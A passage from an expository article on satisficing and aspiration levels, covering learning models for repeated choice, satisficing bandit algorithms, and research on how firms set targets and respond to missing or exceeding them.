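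An option's score is a total, so each use adds to it if the option beats her aspiration and subtracts from it if the option falls short. She makes a habit of options that beat her aspiration and eventually tires of the others.

Suppose one option always pays 1 and another always pays 2. A person with a fixed aspiration of 0.5 who happens to start with the worse option gives it a score of 0.5. The untried option's score is still 0, so she picks the worse one again, its score rises to 1, and she never finds out that the other pays twice as much.

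With a fixed aspiration of 3, both options fall short. The worse one's score drops by 2 each time she uses it, and the better one's drops by 1. Since she always picks the option with the higher score, the two scores fall together, so she uses the better option twice for each use of the worse one, or two-thirds of the time. In general, she uses each option in inverse proportion to its shortfall.

| Fixed aspiration | Long-run share of choices going to the better option |
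|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% or 100%, depending on the first pick |
| 1.5 | 100% |
| 2.1 | 92% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 12 | 52% |

With a standard of 1.5, the worse option disappoints her once, and she then tries the better one and stays with it. A fixed standard can therefore lead to the best option, but only if it is above the second-best pay-off and no higher than the best. She would already have to know the pay-offs to set it there on purpose. If she sets it far too high, she does hardly better than by tossing a coin, because shortfalls of 11 and 10 feel much the same.

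### Realistic and ambitious

Gilboa and Schmeidler update the aspiration level each round, setting it to a weighted average of its previous value and the best average pay-off among the options tried so far. They call such a rule realistic. Unlike the update rule for a single task, which moves the aspiration toward the latest result, this rule means that one option's results can raise the standard for all the others.

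The table shows what happens when the aspiration starts at 10 and moves halfway each round. The person rescores all her past results against her current aspiration.

| Round | Aspiration | Score of worse option | Score of better option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Worse, by chance |
| 2 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 0 | Better |
| 3 | 3.75 | −2.75 | −1.75 | Better |
| 4 | 2.88 | −1.88 | −1.75 | Better |
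| 5 | 2.44 | −1.44 | −1.31 | Better |
| 6 | 2.22 | −1.22 | −0.88 | Better |

As the aspiration approaches 2, the better option's score approaches 0 and the worse one's approaches −1, so she never goes back to the worse one. She ends up choosing what a maximizer would choose, although she still follows the same rule.

A realistic aspiration isn't enough. If hers starts at 0.5 and she picks the worse option first, the aspiration climbs toward 1 but never passes it, so she keeps choosing that option. She also has to be ambitious, which Gilboa and Schmeidler define in two ways. Her aspiration can start high (static ambition), or she can occasionally set it a fixed amount above the best average so far (dynamic ambition). In the dynamic case, she never stops doing this, but the share of rounds in which she does it shrinks to zero. Ambition without realism also fails, because an aspiration that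 stays far above every option produces the near-random choices in the last row of the first table.

When pay-offs vary by chance, the aspiration may have to start higher to keep one unlucky result from putting her off the better option. Suppose the worse option always pays 1 and the better one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, averaging 2. If the aspiration starts at 8 and moves halfway each round, a single 0 on her first try of the better option puts her off it for good. Her aspiration falls almost to 1 before she can tire of the worse option, and by then she is nearly content with it. If the aspiration starts at 100, both options disappoint her so badly that she tries the better one again in the fourth round. The same happens if the aspiration starts at 8 but moves only a tenth of the way each round.

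Gilboa and Schmeidler's first theorem covers such cases. For any finite set of options whose pay-offs have a finite average and variance, and any chosen probability below 1, there is a starting aspiration level high enough that the share of choices going to the best option approaches 100 percent with at least that probability. The level needed depends on the options and the chosen probability, and no single starting level is high enough for every set of options.

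Their second theorem, for dynamic ambition, is stronger. For any starting aspiration and any distributions, the share going to the best option approaches 100 percent with probability 1. They sum up the difference by writing that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

In round 100, the person who was stuck with the pay-off of 1 sets her aspiration at 1.5. The worse option, which she has used 99 times, then has a score of −49.5, so she tries the other one and stays with it. In round 1,000, another push sets her aspiration at 2.5. She has now used the better option 900 times, so its score drops to −450, and she goes back to the worse option for two rounds before her aspiration has come down far enough. The pushes have to become rare because she would keep wasting choices if they happened every few rounds.

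### What the theorem needs

The person in these theorems chooses by an option's total remembered score but sets her aspiration by its average. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend this combination with the example of a man who picks a restaurant every day and sometimes has a visitor. He recommends the restaurant with the best average to the visitor but doesn't go there himself that evening because he ate there the day before.

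Simpler rules that use only totals or only averages don't seem to guarantee the best choice. Someone who chooses by averages alone may never retry an option that did badly in its first few rounds. If she chooses by totals instead, she gets tired of whatever she uses most and goes back to the options she has neglected.

The first theorem also depends on the person rescoring past outcomes as her aspiration changes. If she kept her original disappointment in memory, a good option that she tried early, when her aspiration was highest, could score so low that she never chose it again. The second theorem holds even without rescoring.

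The number of options must also be finite, because a person with a high aspiration would keep trying new ones forever if there were infinitely many. Gilboa and Schmeidler expect a similar result where options resemble one another, but they didn't prove it. For example, a seller who has charged $20 has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01.

It is unclear how much of the result comes from aspirations. The person remembers the average outcome of every option she has tried, so she could reach the same end without aspirations by choosing the option with the highest average and experimenting now and then. Gilboa and Schmeidler grant that many rules guarantee the best choice in this problem. They defend this one on the grounds that people plausibly do scale their hopes to what they have seen and sometimes ask why they can't do better.

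### When a bad result always counts

The learner in Börgers and Sarin's *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000) remembers much less. She has an aspiration level and a probability of choosing each option. She becomes more likely to repeat a choice when its pay-off exceeds her aspiration level, and less likely to repeat it when the pay-off falls short. Her aspiration level moves toward the pay-offs she gets.

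Börgers and Sarin found that a moving aspiration can help in the long run. If her aspiration stayed at 3 while the options yielded 1 and 2, she would keep abandoning even the better option. If it fell to 2, she could settle on that option. But they also found that when moving aspirations produce an effect called probability matching, choices persistently fall short of the maximum.

A person who matches probabilities chooses an option as often as it is the best one. If exactly one of two options pays in each round, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, she picks A 70 percent of the time. She then gets paid in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of rounds, but would get paid in 70 percent if she always picked A. According to Rivas (2011), psychologists and experimental economists have reported this behaviour repeatedly.

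A simplified version of the learner shows where it comes from. Let *p* be her probability of choosing A, and let her aspiration lie between the pay-offs of 0 and 1. After a success, she moves a tenth of the way toward certainty of choosing the same option, and after a failure, a tenth of the way toward certainty of choosing the other. When *p* is 0.95, a success with A raises it by only 0.005, because there is little left to add, while a failure lowers it by 0.095. Counting both options, the average change in *p* per round is

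0.1 × (0.7 − *p*)

so *p* is drawn to 0.7. Smaller steps don't help, since they make *p* fluctuate less around 0.7 without moving the 0.7.

Letting the aspiration adjust doesn't help the reinforcement learner either. An average of past pay-offs lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so option A still disappoints her three times in ten, and each disappointment pushes her toward B. The person in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model also has bad rounds with the best option. But her aspiration settles near that option's average, so good and bad rounds roughly cancel out in its score, while each use of a worse option lowers that option's score by, on average, the gap between its average pay-off and her aspiration. After a thousand rounds, one more bad result hardly changes an average, but it still moves the reinforcement learner as much as it would have in the first round.

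Experiments on matching show that many people fail to maximize even in very simple repeated choices. The experiments are weaker evidence that moving aspirations cause this, because Rivas proves that reinforcement alone can produce matching.

Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, divide problems into those where their model of satisficing can lead to the best choice in the long run and those where it leads to behaviour that is "sensible but not optimal". For certain bandit problems, they also derive how often a satisficer ends up using each option, a prediction that experimenters could test.

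An even simpler satisficer, who stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure, shows how such a division can arise. If option A satisfies her every time and B doesn't, she eventually leaves B and then stays with A. If A satisfies her 90 percent of the time and B 60 percent, she keeps switching between them. She is four times as likely to leave B as to leave A, so she spends 80 percent of her rounds with A and is satisfied in 84 percent of all rounds. Choosing at random would satisfy her 75 percent of the time, and always choosing A would satisfy her 90 percent of the time. More practice won't improve her result, because she remembers only her last round and can't tell an unlucky round from a bad option.

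### Following one's own average

A person whose aspiration is based on her own results can still reach the maximum if she chooses differently. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) models a person who knows the odds of each option and picks the one most likely to reach her aspiration. Her aspiration in each round is centred on the average of everything she has received so far. If every option's pay-offs are spread symmetrically around their average, her choices settle on the option with the highest average.

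For example, a person might choose repeatedly between a safe option, whose payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a risky one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. If her aspiration starts at 0, she picks the safe option, which meets it 98 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the risky one. Her average result then climbs toward 1, and her aspiration rises with it. Once her aspiration passes 0.8, the risky option is more likely to meet it, so she switches, and her aspiration keeps rising toward 2.

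Symmetry makes this work because a symmetric option beats its own average exactly half the time. When a person's aspiration equals the average of the option she is using, any symmetric option with a higher average has a better than even chance of reaching it. Without symmetry, she can get stuck with a worse option. Suppose a gamble pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it averages 10. A person whose aspiration has settled at about 1 will still prefer an option that pays between 0.5 and 1.5, because that option reaches her aspiration about half the time and the gamble does so only a tenth of the time.

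Her attitude to risk never changes in this model. She plays safe when she expects to reach her aspiration and gambles when she doesn't. If her aspiration fell back to 0, she would return to the safe option. She also has less to learn than the others, because she knows the odds from the start and only her aspiration depends on experience.

### Learning without raising the standard

Noise doesn't force a satisficer with a good memory to keep switching options. Machine learning researchers have designed algorithms that estimate each option's average payoff and compare it with a fixed threshold. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, measure the performance of such algorithms by satisficing regret, which adds up how far each chosen option's average falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and two options average 0.6 and 0.7, an algorithm that always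 chooses the first has no satisficing regret, although a maximizer would count a loss of 0.1 in every round.

*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* proves that when some option meets the threshold, a suitable algorithm can keep total satisficing regret below a constant, however many rounds there are. Such a learner does not need to find the best option. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) found that the learner explores forever under one satisficing objective but only a finite number of times under another.

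They also proved that their satisficing objectives are equivalent to maximizing objectives in other standard bandit problems. Despite this mathematical equivalence, a learner with a fixed threshold may not end up with the highest-paying option, as the example with averages of 0.6 and 0.7 shows.

### Which movements reach the maximum?

Repetition turns satisficing into maximizing most reliably when a person's aspiration follows the best average among all the options she has tried and she occasionally raises it above that average. Without these occasional raises, she will still very likely end up maximizing if her aspiration starts high enough and doesn't fall too fast. An aspiration that follows only her own results adapts to whatever she is doing, so a mediocre option can come to feel satisfactory. This kind of aspiration leads to maximizing in DellaVigna and LiCalzi's symmetric setting,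 where she knows the odds, but generally not in Börgers and Sarin's model, where she reacts to one result at a time. With a fixed aspiration, she may settle on any option that meets it.

Experiments have tested only parts of this. In *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, an undated manuscript, participants played a research manager who chose among three investments for 50 rounds. The investments paid 25, 20 and 15 on average, give or take 10. Half of the participants heard that the previous manager had averaged 25 per round and that they should aim to earn more, while the other half heard the same instructions with an average of 20.

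Participants with the higher target chose the best investment in 29.1 rounds on average, compared with 26.3 for the others, and the worst in 7.9 rounds, compared with 9.9. According to the manuscript, this is because a target of 25 makes nearly every result of the worst investment a failure, so people learn faster to avoid it. But the advantage was small. The higher-target group earned 1,108 in total. Choosing at random would have earned about 1,000, and always choosing the best investment about 1,250.

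The higher target could also be a disadvantage when conditions changed. In a second experiment, the worst investment became the best after round 30, and the other two got worse. Over the remaining 20 rounds, participants with the higher target chose the new best investment 5.0 times, compared with 7.5 for the others. In a third experiment, people had 50 rounds after the change, and in the last 20 the higher-target group again chose the best investment more often, 13.8 times compared with 10.1. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorems assume that the distributions never change, so they don't cover such cases.

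Danwitz and von Helversen report a different pattern in *Impact of the Aspiration Level in Exploration Scenarios*. Their participants switched more when the aspiration level was high and performed best when it was medium. But they gave everyone the same required score and made it harder or easier to reach by changing how much the options paid. If the required score in the hard version was well above what any option paid on average, the results fit the first table in this section, where a level far above both options leads to almost random choice. The manuscript's higher target only equalled the best investment's average, so it could still separate that investment from the others.

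Both experiments assigned the aspiration level, so neither tests whether people's own aspirations change in a way that leads to the maximum. An experimenter could run several hundred rounds and ask participants to state an aspiration in each one, as van Baal asked his buyers to do. Their answers would show whether their aspirations follow the latest result or the best average, and whether people who are doing well still raise their aspirations above anything they have seen.

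## How do firms set and revise their targets?

A firm's targets usually have to suit several people who want different things. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, not as a single person seeking the highest profit. For example, a sales manager wants plenty of stock so that no customer has to wait, while a finance manager wants less money tied up in the warehouse. The managers have no common scale for weighing these aims, so they bargain over a minimum for each. They might agree that stock must cover two weeks of orders, that market share must reach 20 percent and that profit must match last year's. Each goal works as a constraint, as in Simon's method for groups.

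The minimums don't have to be consistent with one another, because the firm can attend to them at different times. It might cut its stock in spring, when the finance manager complains, and rebuild it in autumn, when customers complain. Bargaining over every figure from scratch each year would be hard work, so managers start from the firm's own record and the results of comparable firms, as Keum and Eggers (2018) explain in *Setting the Bar*.

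### The formula

Cyert and March expressed this as a weighted average:

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Here *A* is the firm's aspiration level for one goal, *P* is its own performance and *C* is the performance of comparable firms. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Researchers call a standard based on the firm's own past performance a historical aspiration, and one based on comparable firms a social aspiration.

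Suppose a firm had a sales target of 100 and sold 104, while its rivals averaged 130. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new target is 50 + 31.2 + 26 = 107.2. Although the firm beat its old target, the new one is higher than anything it has achieved. The table shows what happens if the firm keeps selling 104 a year, and what would happen if its rivals averaged only 80.

| Year | Target, rivals at 130 | Target, rivals at 80 |
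|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 107.2 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 110.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 | 112.6 | 95.1 |
| In the long run | 114.4 | 94.4 |

Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to the update rule for a single person:

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (*a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>)(*P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *A*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) + *a*<sub>3</sub>(*C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *P*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

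The last term replaces the constant push, *b*. If a firm trails its rivals, its target gets an upward push of 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 every year, and the firm keeps missing the target until it catches up. But comparison with rivals can't raise the targets of every firm in an industry. If every firm uses the same weights and compares itself with the average, the leaders' targets settle below their results by as much as the laggards' targets settle above theirs.

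A market leader seems unlikely to settle for less than it already achieves, and General Motors did not. Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, describes how its share of the American car market fell from 49 percent in 1980 to below 40 percent in 1987. It was still the world's largest car maker and highly profitable, but its managers felt they were in a crisis because decades of dominance had led them to expect a larger share than their competitors. The management researcher Philip Bromiley allowed for this in a 1991 model, in which a firm below the industry average aims for the average and a firm above it aims for 1.05 times its own last result. For example, a firm that sells 104 when its rivals average 80 aims for 109.2.

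### The measurement problem

Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, count only eight earlier published studies that directly measured the targets these formulas are supposed to explain. The other studies calculate an aspiration level from a firm's past results and check whether firms behave differently when their performance is above or below it.

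Whether a result counts as a success or a failure can depend on how researchers calculate the aspiration level. Suppose a firm made a profit of 10 every year, then 14, then 11. If its historical aspiration moves halfway toward each new result, the aspiration for the last year was 12, and the firm missed it. If it moves only a tenth of the way, the aspiration was 10.4, and the firm beat it. Researchers often try many weights for the newest result and keep the ones that best fit the firm's later behaviour. They therefore use the same data to estimate the aspiration level and to show that it affects behaviour.

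A good fit doesn't prove that firms have aspiration levels. Keum and Eggers cite a computer model by Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in which firms that maximize show the same changes in risk-taking that researchers use as evidence of aspirations. Researchers need to observe targets to find out how they change.

### Teams that set their own targets

Business simulations make this possible because participants have to state their targets. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, studied groups acting as the top managers of simulated firms. She compared the simple update rule with models that treat a target as a forecast. Under rational expectations, for example, managers make the best forecast their information allows, so their errors average out to zero. The update rule described the targets most robustly.

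Lant also found an "optimistic bias" in the groups' targets, which corresponds to a positive constant in the update rule, so the groups did more than adjust to what they had achieved. Lant found that the targets did not always move in small steps, and that this kind of learning may eventually lead to the same behaviour as rational choice.

In a later simulation, targets were too low, averaging about 5 percent below the previous year's sales. *Aspiration Adaptation*, an undated working paper by Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, analysed 336 simulated battery makers, each run by a team of MBA students for up to eight years. The teams set a sales target each year. A higher target let them spend more on research, but one very bad miss, or several small ones, bankrupted the firm. Among teams with the same past sales, those with a higher old target tended to set a lower new one, which contradicts Cyert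 and March's assumption that no weight is negative. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the threat of bankruptcy made teams lower targets that their sales didn't justify. The contrast with Lant's groups suggests that an upward bias depends partly on the consequences of missing a target.

Sinha and colleagues then compared four models of how the teams set their targets. The weighted-average model combines a historical and a social aspiration into a single standard, while the separate model lets each have its own effect. Both allow performance above a standard to have a different effect from performance below it. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity, so lower values are better.

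| Model | AIC | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Separate aspirations | 6,307 | 79.4% |
| Weighted average | 6,324 | 79.1% |
| Cyert and March's formula | 6,329 | 79.0% |
| Bromiley's switching rule | 6,896 | 68.9% |

The switching rule clearly did worst, but the first three were nearly tied. Sinha and colleagues used instrumental variables only for Cyert and March's formula. This method corrects for certain biases but fits the data less closely, which may account for the formula's small disadvantage.

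The comparison provides even less evidence about rivals, because the teams had none and played against the computer. Sinha and colleagues instead used a team's own past sales, scaled up by market growth, as its social aspiration. The dominance of this figure in the separate model shows that teams paid attention to the market, but they could do that without caring how other firms were doing.

### Targets set from above

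The people who have to meet a firm's targets often don't set them. A head office may raise a branch's target after a good year even if the branch manager was content with the old one. The increase may reflect the head office's aspirations, or just what it has learned the branch can do. To tell whether decision-makers' own standards rise with success, researchers need to look at targets that those decision-makers control.

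Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, studied actual targets within a company. A unit's new target was higher when its old target was higher and when it had exceeded that target by more, but lower when it had outperformed comparable units. Cyert and March's formula predicts this last effect. In the rearranged version above, outperforming comparable units makes the last term negative, so the target rises by less than the unit's own success would suggest. Mezias and colleagues attribute the effect to managers' efforts to reduce differences between similar units, which seems more like a policy from above than a change in what each unit wanted.

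Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets in executives' bonus plans at 388 listed American companies from 2006 to 2016. On average, an extra dollar of sales in the previous year was associated with an extra 84 cents in the new target, while an extra dollar in the previous year's target was associated with only 5 cents. The sales of the median firm in the industry had no detectable effect. Past sales and past targets were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that the old target had the greatest influence in the financial services company.

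The weights also varied with a company's industry. Luo and Shinkle argue that companies look for opportunities in growing industries, for certainty in unstable ones and for simplicity where they face many competitors. In industries with average growth, the old target had a weight of about 0.07 and past sales had a weight of about 0.83. In industries growing one standard deviation faster, the old target's weight was about 0.19 and that of past sales was about 0.71. In unstable industries, companies relied less on old targets and more on recent sales, both their own and their rivals'. Companies with many competitors relied mainly on their own recent sales.

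These patterns did not hold well for other goals. When Luo and Shinkle repeated the analysis for return on assets, companies with many competitors gave more weight to old targets and less to recent results, the opposite of the pattern for sales. This is a reason to doubt that the industry affects targets the same way for every goal.

The evidence on rivals is equally unstable. The average sales of the top 5 percent and the top 25 percent of firms in an industry predicted higher targets, those of the top 10 percent predicted lower ones, and those of the top 20 percent had no detectable effect. It is hard to see how any way of comparing oneself with others would produce this pattern. Firms may well compare themselves with a few particular rivals, which an industry-wide figure would miss, and managers have some freedom to choose those rivals. Keum and Eggers describe experiments by Audia and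 colleagues in which people playing chief executives usually chose similar firms for comparison, but became more likely to choose weak ones when their own firm had done badly.

### Ratcheting

Accounting researchers have studied whether superiors ratchet budgets and bonus targets, raising them more readily than they lower them. Ratcheting gives managers a reason to delay reporting profit. Suppose a division can make a profit of 110 every year, its target is 100, and its manager earns a bonus on any profit above the target. Head office adds 90 percent of any excess to the next target. If she reports 110 in both years, she exceeds the first target by 10 and the second, now 109, by only 1, for a total of 11. If she instead delays 8 of her first year's profit, she reports 102 and then 118. The second target is only 101.8, so she exceeds her targets by 2 and 16.2, for a total of 18.2. If the target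 had stayed at 100, she would have gained nothing by waiting.

In her first year, this manager looks like someone who stops once she has met her target, but she is maximizing her bonus. She might not have to change how the division works, because accounting judgments, such as how much to set aside for unpaid bills, can move profit from one year to another. Leone and Rock (2002) examined such judgments together with ratcheting in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*.

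The direction of the asymmetry varies between firms, so no single number describes it. *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (2012) reports that firms performing well commonly lowered executives' earnings targets after a miss but rarely raised them, while firms performing poorly commonly raised the targets after executives met them but rarely lowered them. Only the poor performers ratcheted their targets in the usual sense. A study that pooled both kinds of firm could find ratcheting, its reverse or no asymmetry, depending on the mix.

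This difference makes sense if a target reflects what a firm's owners think it could achieve. A good year at a weak firm suggests it can do better, whereas a good year at a strong firm may be partly luck. Owners may also want to keep successful managers by leaving them targets they can beat.

The asymmetry was small among Sinha and colleagues' student teams, who set their own targets. In the weighted-average model, teams whose sales had beaten the combined standard set their next target higher than otherwise similar teams whose sales had not. The difference was about 4 percent of that standard.

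When missing a target can hurt executives, they may rarely exceed it by much. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016) finds that far more firms narrowly beat the goals in their executives' incentive contracts than narrowly miss them, especially when the goal concerns earnings. Chief executives who miss are more likely to lose their jobs. Firms that narrowly beat one goal are also more likely to beat the next. This is weak evidence against ratcheting, since even a strict ratchet would barely raise a target after such a small success. People have little reason to change a target when results stay close to it, as with the taxi driver who goes home at $200.

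### Lenders and investors

Outsiders can also influence a target without setting it. Keum and Eggers point out that publishing an ambitious target helps managers attract money from lenders and investors, but it also makes a miss more likely, and managers who miss a target can lose their jobs. Managers should therefore set higher targets when they badly need money and lower ones when a miss would put their jobs at greater risk.

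Keum and Eggers tested this with 5,952 annual earnings forecasts that American companies published between 2002 and 2012. They measured how aggressive a forecast was by how far it exceeded the company's actual earnings per share, as 44 percent of the forecasts did. They expected debt to make forecasts more aggressive, since indebted companies have fewer other ways to raise money. They also distinguished between institutional investors that owned more than 5 percent of a company and those that owned less. Small investors can sell quickly after bad news, which makes missing a forecast more damaging, whereas large ones tend to stay and monitor the managers.

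| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of missing the forecast |
|---|---|
| Debt relative to assets | +3.9 percentage points |
| Shares held by small institutional investors | −3.1 percentage points |
| Shares held by large institutional investors | +3.1 percentage points |

Debt due within a year accounted for nearly all of the effect of debt, and its effect was clear only in companies with little other money to draw on. This fits the idea that managers aim higher when they need cash soon. March and Zur Shapira had earlier suggested instead that managers facing bankruptcy lower their targets to mere survival. Keum and Eggers think the need for money affects targets over a much wider range of conditions, so both ideas could be right.

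A company can also miss its forecast because business turned out worse than anyone expected, and a company in trouble may borrow more. To rule this out, Keum and Eggers looked at long-term loans that fell due that year, and the result was much the same. Companies had taken out these loans years earlier, so that year's trouble couldn't have caused them. They also compared the forecasts with each company's own earnings trend instead of its actual earnings, and all three effects went in the same direction as before. When they used an estimate based on other firms in the industry, however, companies with more small investors published higher forecasts, not lower ones.

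A more basic doubt is whether these forecasts are aspirations. Their correlation with actual earnings was 0.95, compared with 0.66 for estimates from the company's own trend. Forecasts that accurate may be mainly predictions, like the expected scores that some of Gould's subjects gave when she asked for their aspiration level. Managers also sometimes talk expectations down so that they can beat them. They may have a more ambitious target in mind than the one they publish, and lenders and investors may influence only the published one.

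## What do firms do when they exceed or miss a target?

A firm that misses a target usually starts looking for ways to do better, while a firm that exceeds one tends to leave its routines alone. This is the main prediction of performance feedback theory, which management researchers developed from Cyert and March's book. They call the search that follows a shortfall problemistic search.

Suppose a biscuit maker aims for a profit of 10 and makes 7. Its managers first look close to the problem, perhaps at the price of flour or a product that lost money. If nothing there would raise profit to 10, they consider changes they would have refused a year earlier, such as closing a factory. They stop searching when they find a change they expect to raise profit to 10, even if they might find a way to make 14 by searching longer. If the firm had made 12, they wouldn't have searched.

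The theory also predicts that managers take more risks after a shortfall. This prediction draws on prospect theory, in which people tend to take risks to avoid a loss but avoid risks when they face a gain. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, object that researchers often treat change and risk as one response. A fund manager who swaps her shares for equally volatile ones has changed a lot without taking more risk. If she instead borrows money to buy more of the same shares, she takes more risk without changing her strategy.

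Testing the theory requires data on many firms, including those that did nothing. Greve notes that there are so many firms in the world that someone could probably find cases to support any theory of why they change. Case histories such as that of General Motors seem to fit this one. As the company lost market share in the 1980s, it built cars with Toyota, bought stakes in Asian car makers and created a new brand, Saturn. But Greve points out that it had announced its largest project, a factory programme that eventually cost $40 billion, in 1979, before the loss of market share became an obvious problem.

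### Radio stations and shipyards

Greve found his first evidence by accident while examining data on radio stations in 1993 for a dissertation on another subject, according to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020). The data covered the stations' market shares and format changes, such as a switch from country music to news. Changing format is risky because a station can lose advertisers before it finds new ones.

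In Greve's 1998 study, worse performance made radio stations more likely to change format, whether they were above or below their aspiration level. But Audia and Greve (2006) note in *Less Likely to Fail* that the effect was weaker below it. To illustrate with invented figures, a station exactly at its aspiration level might have a 10 percent chance of changing format in a year. Gaining two points of market share might cut that to 4 percent, while losing two might raise it only to 11 percent. Greve's explanation is that managers are willing to believe all is well until they have strong proof that it isn't.

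Greve (2003) then studied shipbuilders, which are larger and older organizations, in *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*. He separated developing an innovation from launching it. He expected poor performance to make a firm search for solutions, and so spend more on research, and to make its managers more willing to risk a launch. High performance did reduce both research spending and launches.

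The shipbuilding study provides less evidence about failure. Audia and Greve list it among studies that found no effect of performance on risk-taking below the aspiration level. Yet Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts*, cites it as evidence that firms raise research spending when they fall short. Together, Greve's two studies give stronger support to the prediction that firms take fewer risks when they exceed their target than to the prediction that they take more when they miss it.

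### When failure is close

Managers may become more cautious after missing a target. Barry Staw and colleagues argued in 1981 that threats cause stress and anxiety, which narrow people's thinking until they can't come up with bold alternatives. Researchers call this threat rigidity. The psychologist Lola Lopes gave a different reason in 1987. She thought most people have a strong need for security, so after a bad result they want to improve but also fear losing more, and they often choose the safer option.

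March and Shapira tried to reconcile these ideas with the theory. In their model, managers focus on either the aspiration level or the survival point, below which the firm fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take more risk as performance falls further below it, while those who focus on the survival point take less risk as performance approaches it.

For example, two firms each aim for a profit of 10 but expect to make nothing this year. One has reserves of 50 and the other has reserves of 5. Each can take a contract that is equally likely to earn 10 or lose 10, which would give it an even chance of reaching its target. If the contract loses money, the first firm will survive but the second will go bankrupt. Only the second firm therefore has much reason to refuse, even though both expect the same shortfall.

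Audia and Greve tested this idea on 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using 178 yearly observations. The firms had between 538 and 78,104 employees. Expanding a shipyard is risky because demand for ships fluctuates and the equipment is specialized. The firms also guaranteed lifetime employment, so they couldn't easily undo an expansion. Audia and Greve compared each firm's return on equity, its profit relative to the owners' capital, with an aspiration level based on the firm's past returns, giving most weight to recent years.

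On average, a shortfall had no clear effect on investment in machinery, but small and large firms responded in opposite ways. By the study's estimates, a return 10 percentage points below the aspiration level left the smallest firm with about 7 percent less machinery than if it had met its aspiration, and the largest firm with about 31 percent more. The effect changes direction at about 1,600 employees for machinery, but at about 6,600 for a broader measure of expansion that includes buildings and staff, so the study doesn't show how large a firm must be before a shortfall makes it bolder. The estimates for the smallest and largest firms are also rough, because the study covered only 11 firms.

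Small firms may have invested less only because they had less cash. Audia and Greve accounted for this by including each firm's cash flow in their estimates. They also found that expansion strained the finances of small firms more than those of large ones, so small firms had good reason to be careful. This finding fits March and Shapira's model, but it doesn't rule out threat rigidity, because investment figures can't show whether managers considered a bold plan and rejected it or were too anxious to think of one.

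The standard that mattered also differed between industries. In shipbuilding, performance relative to other firms had no detectable effect on expansion, but in radio, comparisons with other stations had strong effects. Audia and Greve suggest this is because shipyards differ so much that managers see their own as unique.

The survival point may matter most to new firms, which usually have few reserves. In *Variable Risk Preferences in New Firm Growth and Survival*, Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2017) studied 14,760 new ventures in professional services and found that attitudes to risk change as a venture ages. Young and old firms may therefore respond differently to the same shortfall.

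### Redefining success

Managers can also avoid responding to a bad result by deciding that it wasn't bad. Researchers call this self-enhancement, because it protects managers' good opinion of themselves. It is easiest when a firm has several goals and meets some but misses others.

Suppose a firm aims for a profit of 10 and a market share of 20 percent. In the first year its profit is 12 but its share is only 17 percent. In the second its profit is only 8 but its share is 22 percent. A manager who wants to solve problems works on market share after the first year and on profit after the second. A manager who wants to look good judges the first year by profit and the second by market share, so she can claim success both times and sees nothing to fix, although the firm missed a goal each year.

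A manager who has two standards for a goal can judge the firm's performance by the more flattering one. If the firm's sales grow by 5 percent while its rivals' grow by 10 percent, she can compare sales with last year's instead of comparing growth with the rivals'. She is harder to contradict if the goal is ambiguous or she holds a powerful position.

Pino Audia and Greve have since proposed two explanations for why firms often respond weakly to poor performance, self-enhancement and attention to the survival point (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, *Unfinished business*, 2023). Tests of these explanations in firms with inconsistent results are fairly recent. Blagoeva and colleagues (2020) studied how chief executives affect research in such firms. They found that executive experience was associated with weaker responses to shortfalls, although they had expected stronger ones because they thought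 experience reduces the need for self-enhancement.

The experienced executives may have been overconfident rather than protecting their image. Gaba and colleagues (2022) also found that experience made managers less responsive to poor performance, and they attributed it to overconfidence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at which goal a manager emphasizes after each result. A manager protecting her image switches to whichever goal she has met, whereas an overconfident manager can keep the same goal and expect to reach it next year.

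### Adding up the studies

Firms have many reasons to respond differently, so individual studies often disagree. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* cites a 2018 review by Posen and colleagues in which only slightly more than half of the studies supported the claim that shortfalls trigger search. The others found no significant effect or the opposite effect.

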